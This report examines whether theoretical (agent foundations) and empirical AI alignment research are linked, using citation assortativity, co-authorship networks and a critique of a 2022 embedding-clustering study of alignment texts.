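# Links between theoretical and empirical AI alignment research: evidence from citations, co-authorship and agenda reviews

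## What are agent foundations and prosaic alignment, and why ask whether they are linked?

AI alignment is the study of how to make artificial intelligence systems pursue the goals that people intend for them, especially systems that could outperform people at most intellectual work. It includes two rather different kinds of research. Agent foundations researchers use mathematics and philosophy to work out what agency, decision, abstraction and goal-directedness are, in terms meant to apply to any powerful AI, whatever its design. Researchers in prosaic alignment, also called empirical or deep-learning alignment, try to align AI built with today's methods, mostly by running experiments on trained neural networks. No published study seems to have counted the citations between the two groups, so any account of how much they read, cite and write with one another has to rely on studies that measured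 related things.

### An example of each

Naturalized induction is a good specimen of an agent foundations question. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, set it out for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. It starts from an ideal predictor that Ray Solomonoff described in 1964. In each turn the predictor sees one bit from its environment and must guess the next. It considers every environment that a computer program could generate and gives simpler ones more weight. In the usual formulation, a string of bits x gets the score

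M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|),

where the sum runs over all programs p whose output begins with x, and |p| is the length of the program in bits. Having seen x, the predictor sets the odds that the next bit is 1 rather than 0 at M(x1) to M(x0).

All this assumes that the predictor is outside the world it predicts and connected to it only by the stream of bits, but a real AI runs on hardware inside the world. The only possible environments are then those that contain the agent. Soares and Fallenstein ask what that set of environments is, what it would mean to prefer simpler environments within it, and how to score the agent. Work on such questions typically produces definitions and proofs. One example is Cole Wyeth and Marcus Hutter's *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, which Arb Research lists in its annual catalogue of research agendas, *Shallow review of technical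 AI safety, 2025*.

A typical question in prosaic alignment is whether a language model that picks up one mild bad habit in training will behave worse in general, and how a trainer could prevent it. One proposed answer is inoculation prompting. Researchers add an instruction during training that explicitly asks for the bad habit, then leave it out when they test the model and measure whether the habit persists. Arb Research lists two papers on the method, one led by Daniel Tan and the other by Nevan Wichers. According to both titles, asking for the behaviour in training can reduce it at test time. Prosaic work typically produces experimental results about particular models, which another team with the same models could try to repeat.

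The two groups also publish differently. Much agent foundations work appears as posts on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, public discussion sites that don't require formal peer review. Prosaic work appears mostly as papers on arXiv, the online repository of scientific preprints, and at machine-learning conferences. Some theorists put papers on arXiv and some experimenters write forum posts, but a bibliographic database that covers only formal papers will still miss a good deal of the theory. Author lists also differ in length. Arb Research credits authors for 26 entries under agent foundations and three neighbouring agendas, and 18 of those have a single author. None of the 16 entries under the heading for adjusting models after their initial training has a single author, and the reviewers shortened the author list to "et al." for 12 of them. These proportions are rough, because the entries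 are selected outputs and a few are loosely catalogued.

### Where the names came from

The names "agent foundations" and "prosaic alignment" both date from 2016. MIRI had first published its research agenda as "Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests". In a July 2016 update to *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014), MIRI announced that the paper would appear in a book under a new title beginning "Agent Foundations". The new title was meant to distinguish it from a second agenda, on advanced machine-learning systems, which MIRI planned to pursue in parallel. In describing the second agenda, MIRI also noted a fair amount of overlap between both of its programmes and "Concrete problems in AI safety", a 2016 list of practical research problems by authors at Google, OpenAI and elsewhere. According to Issawiki's *Agent foundations*, an entry in a personal wiki, MIRI cancelled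 the machine-learning programme when two of its researchers left.

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote "Concrete problems", introduced the term "prosaic" in November 2016. He called an artificial general intelligence (AGI) "prosaic" if people could build it by giving known learning algorithms more computing power and data, without any qualitatively new idea about how intelligence works. He put the chance of prosaic AGI at more than 10 percent and argued that it should be the largest focus of alignment research. One reason was that alignment work matters most if powerful AI arrives soon, in which case it is more likely to be prosaic. He also expected whatever AI people did build to share many of its problems with prosaic AI.

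Christiano acknowledged that some researchers, especially at MIRI, thought aligning such systems was probably infeasible. He replied that nobody had a rigorous argument for this. If it were true, he said, people needed to find out, because they would then have to rely on coordination to prevent a catastrophe.

Soares and Fallenstein had made the case for theory first. They recalled an experiment in which a search algorithm, used to design an oscillating circuit, turned the tracks of a circuit board into a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby computers. Tests on a simplified simulation of the board would not have revealed this. They argued that when a system is more capable than its designers, the designers need a formal understanding of why it should behave well, in addition to good test results. They used computer chess as an example. Edgar Allan Poe argued in 1836 that no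 mere machine could play the game, but in 1950 Claude Shannon described an idealised solution that searches the tree of possible moves. Searching the whole tree is infeasible, but without the idea of the tree it would be hard to explain why any practical shortcut should work.

Soares and Fallenstein chose "uncrowded" problems, meaning ones that ordinary AI research was unlikely to solve, so from the start their agenda had little related work to cite or be cited by. They also divided formal understanding into knowing exactly what problem a system should solve and knowing why a given practical system solves it. Theorists could start on the first part immediately, but the second had to wait for practical systems and would then require contact with the people who build and study them.

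Researchers in agent foundations disagree about what kind of discipline it is. Alex Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations: not really math, not really science*, contrasts it with science, where a theory must match observations, and with mathematics, where theorems need not reflect anything real. He finds it hard to see how experiments would be relevant to his own work. The obvious reply is that experiments show whether a mathematical framework describes anything at all. A response to Altair's post, *agent foundations paradigmatizing in math and science*, concludes that the question "isn't well settled".

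### A disputed border

Christiano originally used "prosaic" to describe the kind of AI under study, without specifying a research method. In 2016 he wrote that none of the existing alignment proposals were developed enough for anyone to write the code. The term later became strongly associated with experiments. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) describes research based on experiments with AI systems, or at least indirectly motivated by empirical data, as having "come to dominate the field". "Agent foundations" refers to both a subject (idealised agents) and a method (proof and conceptual analysis). A theorem about neural networks therefore shares its method with agent foundations but its subject with prosaic alignment.

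There is a lot of such work. One example is research using singular learning theory, a branch of mathematical statistics concerned with models in which many different parameter settings produce the same behaviour. Alignment researchers use it to study how structure forms in a network during training. Arb Research lists this work under interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained models, with entries ranging from the paper *Programs as Singularities* to a study of small transformers, the type of network used in current language models.

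Another case is debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question so that a human judge can supervise work too hard to check directly. Some researchers run debates and measure the results, while others prove what honest debaters could achieve. The catalogue lists one paper on the safety case for debate twice, under "Debate", which is not classed as theory, and under a theoretical heading for proofs about training. The same theoretical heading also contains a paper on what direct preference optimisation, a common way to fine-tune language models, can learn about diverse human values.

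How theory is defined can change the result of any count, so two definitions are useful. Both start from the nine agendas that Arb Research places under "Theory".

Narrow theory comprises four of the nine:

- agent foundations itself;
- tiling agents, on how an AI that modifies itself can preserve its goals;
- natural abstractions, on how systems form concepts and whether the concepts of different systems can be translated into each other;
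- the learning-theoretic agenda, Vanessa Kosoy's programme for a mathematical theory of intelligent agents that would cover both humans and AI.

Wide theory includes all nine agendas. It adds asymptotic guarantees (proofs that a safety process would work given enough data, training time and network capacity) and heuristic explanations (formal accounts of a network's behaviour, meant to predict when an unusual input will lead to extreme behaviour). It also adds high-actuation spaces, an attempt to describe a system's goals independently of the hardware it runs on, and two agendas on corrigibility, which means accepting correction and shutdown. The results below cover both definitions wherever the data can be split that way.

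Neither definition quite matches the original agenda. According to Issawiki, "agent foundations" at first covered all of MIRI's work, including corrigibility and the learning of human values. Narrow theory excludes the corrigibility agendas, so an experimental paper that cites MIRI's early work on corrigibility is linked to agent foundations in the 2014 sense and to wide theory, but not to narrow theory in the 2025 sense. Wide theory is too broad because it includes cryptographers' papers on hidden backdoors in neural networks, which have little to do with idealised agents. Links between wide theory and experiment may therefore show only that mathematicians who study neural networks cite experiments on neural networks.

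### Three hypotheses

Research on agent foundations and prosaic alignment might form one connected literature or two separate clusters, or the two might have common origins but little connection now. The table lists the evidence that each hypothesis predicts.

| Hypothesis | Citations | Shared authors | Agenda lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| One connected literature | Run in both directions, about as often as the sizes of the groups would suggest | Many people publish on both sides in the same years | The same names and papers recur under theoretical and empirical headings |
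| Two separate clusters | Stay inside each group, in old and new papers alike | Few in any period | Names and papers barely overlap in any year |
| Common ancestry, little present exchange | Both groups cite the same early works, but recent papers seldom cite across the border | Mostly on early papers, or people who moved from one side to the other | Early lists mix the two kinds of work more than later ones do |

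The number of citations between theoretical and experimental work depends partly on the size of each group. If, for example, 5 percent of alignment papers were theoretical and authors chose references without regard to group, 5 percent of the references in experimental papers would go to theoretical papers, while 95 percent of those in theoretical papers would go to experimental ones. A low count of citations to theory is therefore weak evidence of separation unless it is compared with such a baseline. Standard network measures make this kind of correction.

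The dates of links also matter, because a database that pools ten years of papers could make the two areas look well connected even if every link between them were eight years old. Only data sorted by year can distinguish shared origins from ongoing exchange. The purpose of a citation matters too, since a paper that lists a theoretical work as background reading depends on it less than one that uses its theorem.

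Theory itself is not necessarily one cluster either. At the end of its review, Arb Research quotes Abram Demski, who works on agent foundations, describing a decade-long "trend of divergence" among research partners, followed more recently by a sense of "shared space". The colleague he names, Scott Garrabrant, is also a theorist, so the quote is not evidence that theorists and experimenters are growing closer. The divergence he describes does suggest that a theoretical paper may lack links to experimental work partly because it has few links to other research of any kind.

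### What hangs on the answer

Whether the two literatures are linked affects what "AI safety research" means. If they are, a survey or reading list can reasonably treat a theorem about self-modifying agents and an experiment on a chatbot as contributions to one body of knowledge. Otherwise, the term covers separate bodies of work by people who share a concern and perhaps a social circle. A claim about "what safety researchers have found" would then need to specify which researchers, and growth in the field as a whole could hide stagnation in one part of it.

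Funding also depends on whether the two fields are linked. Arb Research lists two British public bodies, the AI Security Institute and the research funding agency ARIA, among the backers of the learning-theoretic agenda, alongside private philanthropy. Several theoretical agendas are meant to produce practical results through experiment. In the agenda that uses formal models to predict how powerful systems will behave, researchers are supposed to prove when a hypothesis holds, test it where feasible, and then design better training environments. Researchers working on natural abstractions hope to find the concepts inside a trained system and redirect its search towards what users value. Both plans need someone to apply the theory to working models. MIRI, the institute that gave agent foundations its name, changed course in 2024, which makes it less safe to assume that its former researchers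 will do this.

A funder who expects theory to make AI safer within a few years is counting on experimenters to use it, and early signs of this should appear in what they cite and whom they write with. A lack of citations would not prove the theory worthless, because researchers can pick up ideas in conversation without citing them, and some theorists work on systems that nobody has built yet.

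## How can citations and shared authorship show that two literatures are connected?

To measure the links between two groups of papers, an analyst can sort each citation by the group that makes it and the group that receives it. This table uses invented numbers for a field in which theory papers cite other papers in the field 100 times and empirical papers do so 900 times.

| Citing papers | To theory | To empirical work | Citations made |
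|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Empirical | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Citations received | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Of the 1,000 citations, 935 are to papers in the same group as the citing paper. The two groups are less separate than this suggests, because the empirical literature is so large that 800 of the citations would stay within a group even if authors ignored the distinction between theory and experiment.

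### Comparing the table with chance

The expected count for a cell is the number of citations one group makes multiplied by the share of all citations the other group receives. An observed-to-expected ratio of 1 means that one group cites the other as often as chance predicts. Empirical work receives 87.5 percent of all citations, so if theorists cited without regard to group, 87.5 of their 100 citations would go to empirical work. The actual number is 20, a ratio of 20/87.5, or 0.23. Theory receives 12.5 percent of all citations, so the expected number from empirical papers is 112.5 of their 900. The actual number is 45, a ratio of 0.40.

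Citations from theorists to experimenters and from experimenters to theorists both fall short of their expected counts by 67.5. The shortfalls are always equal in a table with two groups, because the totals are fixed and a citation missing from one cell must appear in another. The two ratios differ only because the expected counts differ, so they don't show that theorists are more reluctant to cite experimenters than experimenters are to cite theorists.

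Newman's assortativity coefficient reduces the whole table to one number. Newman, in *Mixing patterns in networks*, defines it as

r = (Σe_ii − Σa_i b_i) / (1 − Σa_i b_i).

Here e_ij is the fraction of all citations that run from group i to group j, so e_ii is the fraction that stay inside group i. The fraction of all citations that group i makes is a_i, and the fraction that it receives is b_i. The sign Σ means a sum over the groups. For the invented table:

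- Σe_ii = 0.080 + 0.855 = 0.935
- Σa_i b_i = (0.100 × 0.125) + (0.900 × 0.875) = 0.800
- r = (0.935 − 0.800) / (1 − 0.800) = 0.675

The numerator is the excess of within-group citations over chance, and the denominator is what that excess would be if every citation were within its own group. The coefficient is 0 when citations cross between groups as often as chance predicts, 1 when none cross, and negative when more cross than chance predicts. Newman found 0.621 for race among heterosexual partners in a 1992 San Francisco study, and 0.586 for American college football teams playing others in their own conference. A value of 0.675 is therefore strong sorting by ordinary standards.

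Network researchers also use the numerator of r alone and call it modularity. *Interior--Boundary Assortativity Profiles on Networks and Applications to SIS Epidemic Dynamics* (2026) restates the result that r is modularity divided by 1 − Σa_i b_i. The modularity of the invented table is only 0.135, so a reader who mistook it for r would badly underestimate the separation.

Newman also shows how to estimate the error in r by removing one citation at a time, recalculating r, and adding up the squared changes. For the invented table, the standard error is about 0.04. It would be about 0.12 with a tenth as many citations in the same proportions. The method treats citations as independent, but thirty citations from one reference list aren't, so the real uncertainty is larger.

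### What unequal size does to the numbers

Only 5 percent of the citations in empirical papers go to theory (45 of 900), but those 45 make up 36 percent of all the citations theory receives (45 of 125). Theory papers give 20 percent of their citations to empirical work, but these make up just 2.3 percent of the citations empirical work receives. An analyst who reads the reference lists of empirical papers will therefore find that they hardly ever cite theory, while one who looks up who cites theory papers will find a large outside readership. Such differences can arise when one literature is much smaller than the other, so a citation percentage is of little use unless its author says what it is a percentage of.

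The ratio also depends on the baseline. The ratios above use each group's share of citations received to calculate the expected count, but an analyst could use its share of papers instead. If theory made up 5 percent of papers, the expected count would be 45 citations in 900, the same number experimenters give it, and the ratio would be 1.0 instead of 0.40. A ratio based on the share of papers shows whether experimenters cite the average theory paper as often as the average paper. A ratio based on the share of citations shows whether they cite theory as often as the field as a whole does, including the theorists who cite one another.

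For the same reason, r does not measure how popular a literature is. If theorists and experimenters both gave 80 percent of their citations to theory, r would be zero, even though both groups were reading theory.

Karimi and Oliveira (2022), in *On the inadequacy of nominal assortativity for assessing homophily in networks*, argue that the coefficient works poorly when groups differ greatly in size, although Newman intended it to handle such groups and criticised an earlier measure that did not. They generated random networks with the preference for one's own group fixed at 0.8 (0.5 would mean no preference) and varied only the size of the minority. As the minority shrank, r fell from 0.6 towards 0. They propose dividing each cell of the table by the sizes of the two groups before calculating r. On GitHub, a site where programmers collaborate and where women were 6 percent of the network,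 the ordinary coefficient for gender was 0.04 and the adjusted one about 0.15. Among computer scientists who wrote papers together, the share of women roughly doubled between 1980 and 2010, which raised the ordinary coefficient while the adjusted one stayed near 0.15.

Comparisons of r over time can be seriously misleading. If empirical alignment research grows faster than theory, r can fall even if researchers' citation preferences stay the same, and the two literatures would appear to be converging.

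The totals also limit the possible values of r, as Karimi and Oliveira note, citing earlier work. In the invented table, theory receives 125 citations but makes only 100, so at least 25 must come from outside. With these totals, r can range only from −0.125 to 0.875. Publishing the four cells is safest, because readers can calculate the rest from them.

### What citation counts leave out

A citation index records a citation only if it covers both the citing work and the cited one, which is a particular problem for theorists' forum posts. In the forum thread *google scholar is now listing some ea forum posts*, one commenter found only about 48 links from the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, in Google Scholar. Another suspected that Google had found the posts because academic papers cited them. If so, the index over-represents posts that have already reached an academic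 audience, and a study that relies on it will overstate how widely papers cite the forums.

Missing posts can lower r, making theory look less insular than it is. Suppose an index includes all the empirical papers in the invented field but only a random half of the theoretical works. It loses half the citations between theory and experiment but three quarters of those within theory, because a citation is counted only if both works are indexed. The coefficient falls from 0.675 to about 0.53. Theory also looks less cited than it is, since only 2.6 percent of the empirical papers' indexed citations go to it. Real gaps in coverage are unlikely to be random, so this example can't be used to correct r.

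Researchers may also use an idea without citing its source. Meng, Varol and Barabási (2023), in *Hidden Citations Obscure True Impact in Science*, searched the full text of physics papers for phrases that clearly refer to a particular discovery, such as "quantum discord", and checked whether those papers cited the work that introduced it. They found uncited mentions, which they call hidden citations, for 343 topics. The founding papers had on average about as many hidden citations as explicit ones, and the 1981 paper on cosmological inflation had 8.8 times as many. The more often physicists mentioned a topic, the less likely they were to cite its source. In most of the topics examined closely, around 60 percent of the hidden citations came from papers that cited another work that cited the source, so the link could often be traced through that intermediate work.

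An experimenter who writes "corrigibility" without citing MIRI's early work may likewise be drawing on it. But the physics figures come from famous discoveries, whose founding papers average 434 explicit citations each, and there is no reason to expect the same rate in a small, young field. A shared word is also weak evidence of influence, since its meaning may have changed as it spread. Comparing whole texts, for instance with embeddings (lists of numbers that place similar texts close together), can detect shared vocabulary but has the same weakness.

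The opposite error is to count citations that reflect no influence. *Citation accuracy, citation noise, and citation bias* (Bornmann and Leibel, 2025) reviews the evidence on why researchers cite. Studies have classed up to half of citations as perfunctory, meaning the citing paper would lose nothing of substance without them, and up to 40 percent as persuasive, meaning they lend authority to an argument. Most studies of citation errors find them in 10 to 20 percent of cases. In one survey, 9,380 authors in 15 fields answered questions about 17,154 of their citations, and 54 percent of these had little or no influence on them. If that rate held in the invented field, only about 21 of the 45 citations from experiment to theory would reflect more than a little influence.

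Citation habits also differ between disciplines. Bornmann and Leibel mention a study which found that linguists tend to cite earlier work in support, while philosophers more often engage with it critically. Agent foundations is partly philosophy, so dense citation among theorists may reflect a long-running dispute.

Citation counts also depend on when papers were published. If much of the theory in a database is old and most of the experiments are new, theorists will appear to ignore experiments that didn't yet exist. Recent papers of both kinds will have few citations because there has been little time to cite them. Researchers can correct for this by sorting citations by the year of the citing paper and calculating expected counts only from work that was already available, but few databases are large enough once the theory papers are divided by year.

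### Mention, test and use

Since so many citations carry little weight, it helps to grade them by what the citing paper does with the cited work:

- **Mention:** the work appears only as background, for example in a list of papers that have discussed a risk.
- **Test:** the citing paper defines an idea from the work precisely enough to examine it, or runs an experiment on it.
- **Use:** a theorem, method or result from the work does a job in the citing paper, which would have to change if the cited work turned out to be wrong.

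An experimental paper on whether language models resist being shut down might cite a theoretical paper on corrigibility. The citation counts as a mention if the experimental paper only names the theoretical one in its introduction. It counts as a test if the experimenters turn the theoretical definition into a measurement and apply it to a model, whether or not the model behaves as the theory predicts. It counts as a use if they train the model with a method that relies on a proof from the theoretical paper. When a paper cites the same work several times, it gets the highest grade among those citations.

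The scale resembles one computer scientists use to classify citations automatically. Cohan, Ammar and colleagues (2019), in *Structural Scaffolds for Citation Intent Classification in Scientific Publications*, trained a model to assign citations to types such as background, use of methods and comparison of results. *Can LLMs Predict Citation Intent?* (2025) defines the method class as making use of "a method, tool, approach or dataset". The background class corresponds closely to the scale's "mention" grade, and the method class to much of its "use" grade. The third class fits less well. It covers papers that compare their findings with another paper's, but a theoretical paper often has no findings, only a concept that others could test. The scale has a separate grade for tests because that case matters most for links between theory and experiment.

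The grades measure how close a link is, not approval or importance. An experiment that refutes a theoretical claim is therefore a closer link than an approving mention in an introduction. Grading takes time because someone has to read the passage around each citation, so it suits dozens of papers better than thousands. Two readers may also disagree about whether a borrowed definition amounts to a test.

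### Networks of co-authors

A co-authorship network links two researchers if they have written a paper together. Its giant component is the largest group in which a chain of co-authors connects every pair of researchers. In *Who is the best connected scientist?*, Newman measured this component for papers from 1995 to 1999 in several databases. It contained 93 percent of authors in biomedicine, 71 percent in theoretical high-energy physics and 57 percent in computer science, though he suspected that poor coverage had lowered the last two figures. *Two Decades of Network Science as seen through the co-authorship network* (2019) found 32,904 of 52,406 authors, or 63 percent, in the giant component of network science, which draws on many disciplines. Large components are normal, so finding one in AI safety would not be remarkable.

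A co-authorship network can have a giant component, a connected group containing most of its authors, even when theorists and experimenters rarely work together. Suppose five people sign a theory paper, five sign an empirical paper, and one person, Zoe, signs both. All nine people form a single component, but without Zoe there would be two separate groups of four. She is the only connection between the four other theorists and the four experimenters, so all 16 possible pairings between those groups depend on her. If an analyst labels her a theorist, 16 of the 20 co-author links stay within a group and the assortativity coefficient, r, is 0.58. If the analyst leaves her out as a mixed case, r is 1. A giant component is therefore weak evidence of integration. Its absence would be stronger evidence of separation, because even one shared author is enough to join two groups.

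Betweenness centrality identifies people like Zoe. It counts the shortest paths between other pairs of people that run through a given person. If two paths are equally short, each counts as half. Zoe scores 16 and everyone else scores zero. In real fields, according to *Twenty Years of Network Science* (2020), the most central authors are typically well-established researchers who work in several areas and connect them. But someone with high betweenness may connect two groups of experimenters rather than theory with experiment. To find people who connect theory with experiment, an analyst has to count only the paths between theorists and experimenters.

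Most analysts also give the links different weights, since a paper's only two authors probably know each other better than two of a hundred co-authors. Newman gives each pair on a paper with n authors a weight of 1/(n − 1) and adds up the weights over all their joint papers. Two people who wrote three papers together, with two, three and four authors, get a total weight of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 = 11/6. Under this rule, each joint paper adds 1 to an author's total, however long the author list. *What holds AI safety together?*, a map of 200 AI safety papers, uses 1/√(n − 1) and calls it Newman's weighting. With the square root, a paper with 101 authors adds 10 to each author's total, while a paper with two still adds 1. Since empirical papers tend to have more authors than theoretical ones, the square root shifts weight towards the empirical side.

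Theorists are at a disadvantage in co-authorship networks however the links are weighted. Newman's high-energy theorists had an average of 3.9 collaborators over five years, compared with 15.1 for astrophysicists and 18.1 for biomedical researchers. When he ranked physicists by their average distance from everyone else, without weights, experimentalists always came first. Papers with a single author create no links at all. Newman mentions the mathematician Lucien Godeaux, who wrote 643 of his 644 papers alone and so has no chain of co-authors leading to the prolific collaborator Paul Erdős. Most of the agent foundations work in the 2025 agenda review is also by single authors, so a co-authorship study would leave it out.

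### Why some researchers prefer co-authorship

Network studies of AI safety nevertheless usually rely on co-authorship. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, argue that it shows collaboration most directly, whereas citations are noisy, run in one direction and are an imperfect sign of how readers received an idea. The PhD students who made the 200-paper map were studying collaboration rather than influence, but they considered citations too. They found no convincing way to adjust for a paper's age in a fast-moving field of posts and preprints, and they thought citations were much harder to interpret than shared bylines.

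These are good reasons for a study of who works with whom, but they are less persuasive when the question is whether experimenters build on theory. A co-authorship network would not record the influence of a theorist's solo paper on fifty experiments, but it would gain dozens of links if that theorist joined a laboratory and helped run its experiments, even if no theory went into the work. The links also have no direction, so they can't show which side is borrowing from the other. Roytburg and Miller acknowledge the main limitation, which is that their results measure social and institutional separation, and ideas may still pass between groups whose members never write together.

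## Do the texts of the two kinds of research fall into separate clusters?

The only large study to compare the wording of theoretical and empirical alignment research found that the two form separate clusters, although part of the split may come from where researchers published. *Understanding AI alignment research* (Kirchner, Smith and colleagues, 2022) used software to group alignment posts and papers by the similarity of their titles and opening text. One of the five resulting clusters corresponds closely to agent foundations, and two others consist mainly of applied work. In a shorter version written for a forum, the team concluded that foundations work "remains largely disconnected" from applied research. They based this on the distance between the clusters on a map of the texts and didn't count citations between them.

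### How the study grouped the texts

Kirchner and colleagues collected many kinds of writing on alignment, including books, blogs, newsletters and interview transcripts, but their analysis used only 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum and 707 papers from arXiv. The papers came from a 2020 bibliography that the team extended by hand. The analysis left out some work that theorists published elsewhere, including 479 articles on MIRI's website. The team thought serious bias was unlikely because authors often repost or announce such work on the forum.

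To compare the texts, the team used SPECTER, a language model that turns a scientific paper's title and abstract into an embedding of 768 numbers. Forum posts often have no abstract, so the team used the first two to five paragraphs of each post instead.

They then grouped the embeddings with the k-means algorithm. The analyst chooses the number of clusters, k, and the algorithm places k centres among the texts. It assigns each text to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its texts, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. The team chose k = 5 by checking how much variation remained within the clusters as k increased, and acknowledged that the choice was partly subjective. K-means always returns k clusters, even if there are no gaps in the data, so the five clusters are not evidence of five separate literatures.

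Finally, the team mapped the texts with an algorithm called UMAP, which reduced each embedding from 768 numbers to two and is designed to keep each text close to its nearest neighbours. They set it to consider 250 neighbours and found that other settings made little difference, except that the map became unstable below 40. UMAP mainly preserves neighbourhoods, so the distance between two far-apart groups on the map is a poor guide to how different they are.

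### The five clusters

| Cluster | Articles | Subject | Most prolific authors (articles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alignment | 567 | AI that acts in an environment, usually trained by rewarding good actions | S. Levine (55), P. Abbeel (34), A. Dragan (29), S. Russell (23), S. Armstrong (22) |
| Alignment foundations | 988 | Formal and conceptual groundwork for alignment | S. Armstrong (154), S. Garrabrant (95), A. Demski (94), J. Wentworth (57), "Diffractor" (44) |
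| Tool alignment | 593 | AI that turns an input into an output, such as a language model | J. Steinhardt (20), D. Hendrycks (17), E. Hubinger (14), P. Christiano (13), P. Kohli (11) |
| AI governance | 383 | Politics, economics and ethics of the transition to advanced AI | D. Kokotajlo (21), A. Dafoe (19), G. Worley III (11), J. Clark (10), S. Armstrong (9) |
| Value alignment | 670 | Learning human preferences and preventing AI from acting against them | S. Armstrong (54), S. Byrnes (32), P. Christiano (29), R. Ngo (25), R. Shah (25) |

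In an appendix, Kirchner and colleagues call the second cluster "agent foundations". They chose the clusters' names by looking at who wrote the most in each, then checked the names against the most common words. The label therefore can't be confirmed by the fact that Garrabrant and Demski wrote the most in that cluster. But SPECTER didn't receive the authors' names, so it is informative that different people dominate different clusters.

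Armstrong is among the top five authors in four of the clusters, and Christiano in two. Of the top five in foundations, only Armstrong is also in the top five for either applied cluster, agent alignment or tool alignment. But a foundations author with ten papers on tool alignment would not make the list for that cluster, because the fifth author there has 11.

Most texts in the foundations, governance and value alignment clusters were on the forum, while most in the agent alignment and tool alignment clusters were on arXiv. The team called the first three clusters theoretical and the other two applied. Their "theory" is therefore even broader than wide theory, which excludes governance. The foundations cluster best matches narrow theory.

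Output was also most unequal in foundations. The team measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all authors have written the same number of articles and approaches 1 if one of many authors has written them all. Three authors with 1, 1 and 10 articles would give a coefficient of 0.5. The top five authors in foundations wrote at most 45 percent of its articles (444 of 988), compared with at most 13 percent in tool alignment (75 of 593). These are upper limits because an article by two of the five counts twice. The inequality shows that a few people wrote much of the foundations research. In the forum version, the team also took it as a sign that this research was insular, but a few authors can have many readers in other areas.

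The cluster sizes add up to 3,201, but the two sources contain only 2,845 texts, a difference of 356. The team doesn't explain this in the paper or in the documentation for the published data, *AI Alignment Research Dataset* (2022). The totals may refer to different versions of the collection, since the analysis used forum posts downloaded on 21 March 2022 and the published counts are from 4 June. But the forum was growing, so the June total should be larger, unless the team removed duplicates or other texts in between. The analysis could also have included a third source, the 372 full-length manuscripts from outside arXiv. That would give 3,217 texts, which is 16 too many, and would contradict the team's description of the analysis. The cluster sizes are best treated as approximate.

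### What SPECTER can reveal about citations

SPECTER does carry some information about citations, because its developers used them to train it. Cohan, Feldman and colleagues (2020), in *SPECTER*, started with an existing model of scientific language and trained it on about 684,000 sets of three papers. Each set contained a query paper Q, a paper P⁺ that it cites and a paper P⁻ that it doesn't. The penalty for each set was

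max(d(Q, P⁺) − d(Q, P⁻) + 1, 0),

where d is the distance between two embeddings. If the cited paper is at a distance of 3 and the uncited one at 3.5, the penalty is 0.5. It falls to zero once the uncited paper is at least one unit farther away than the cited one. In this way the model learns to place papers close together if one is likely to cite the other.

Once trained, SPECTER uses only a paper's title and abstract, not its references, so its embeddings amount to a prediction, based on wording, of what the paper is likely to cite. Cohan and colleagues tested these predictions by having the model rank up to five cited papers and 25 randomly chosen uncited ones for each of 1,000 query papers. Its average precision, which is 100 when all the cited papers come first, was 88.3, compared with 48.3 for the original language model and 25.1 for a random order. A large distance between two groups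 of papers in the SPECTER embeddings is therefore some reason to expect few citations between them.

This reasoning is less secure for alignment research. Predicting whether a paper on robots will cite a theorem about corrigibility is much harder than predicting that it won't cite a randomly chosen paper from another field. SPECTER's training data also came from a database of academic papers, whereas about three quarters of the texts in the alignment study were forum posts. The training data therefore contained few or no examples of how forum posts refer to one another.

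The choice of uncited papers causes a subtler problem. For two of the five training sets built around each query paper, Cohan and colleagues chose a paper that the query paper does not cite but one of its references does. Suppose an experimenter cites a recent paper on shutdown but not MIRI's early work on corrigibility, which that paper cites. Many of the hidden citations in physics arose in the same way. In such cases, SPECTER's training pushes the experiment and the original theory apart, even though the experiment draws on the theory. Distance between embeddings may therefore underestimate how much experimenters owe to older theory.

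Kirchner and colleagues caution that texts in the same cluster need not share a method or research agenda. A theoretical paper and an experimental one can also address the same problem but end up in different clusters because they use different vocabularies.

### Could the difference be one of style?

Forum posts and academic papers are written differently, even when they cover the same subject. A post may begin with an anecdote or a reply to another post, while an abstract summarises methods and results in a conventional order. Since most of the foundations texts were posts and most of the applied texts were papers, an algorithm that separated posts from papers would also appear to separate theory from experiment.

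Suppose, for example, that an embedding has only two numbers, one for subject (1 for theory, −1 for experiment) and one for style (2 for a post, −2 for a paper). A theoretical post is then 2 units from an experimental post but 4 units from a theoretical paper. If theorists write 90 posts and 10 papers, and experimenters write 10 posts and 90 papers, k-means with two clusters will put all the posts in one and all the papers in the other. Theory makes up 90 percent of the cluster of posts, so an analyst would probably label it "theory", although the algorithm grouped the texts by style.

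Embeddings can group texts by source as well as by subject. Fan, Sachan and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium Is Not the Message*, clustered US senators' tweets together with summaries of congressional bills and found that one source or the other dominated some of the clusters, even when both covered the same subjects. They then changed the embeddings just enough that no linear classifier could identify which source a text came from. When they tested this on newspaper articles, bill summaries and executive orders that people had already sorted by policy area, the clusters matched the policy areas better for all ten embedding models tested. With one model, cluster purity, a measure of how far each cluster contains a single policy area, rose from 0.27 to 0.41.

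Kiepura, Ash and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?*, found an even clearer case with k-means itself. They applied it to summaries of Swiss court decisions in German, French and Italian, without specifying the number of languages. The clusters matched the languages so closely that they worked as well as the correct language labels in a later step of the analysis. The match was weaker for summaries of US Supreme Court cases from three different publishers. Whether k-means sorts texts by source depends on the collection, so researchers have to check each one. Kiepura and colleagues also note that embeddings can reflect an author's identity and writing style. This is relevant to the foundations cluster, where five people wrote up to 45 percent of the articles.

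Neither result proves that style produced the clusters in the alignment study, and SPECTER was not among the ten models that Fan and colleagues tested. However, Kirchner and colleagues listed formatting differences between posts and papers as a remaining source of bias in a footnote to the forum version.

Subject matter, not just style, must explain some of the divisions between clusters, since some of them separate texts with a similar format. Foundations, value alignment and governance texts all appeared mostly on the forum, yet k-means put them in three different clusters. It also separated agent alignment from tool alignment, although both appeared mostly on arXiv. The boundary between theoretical and applied work is the hardest to interpret because it coincides with the boundary between the forum and arXiv.

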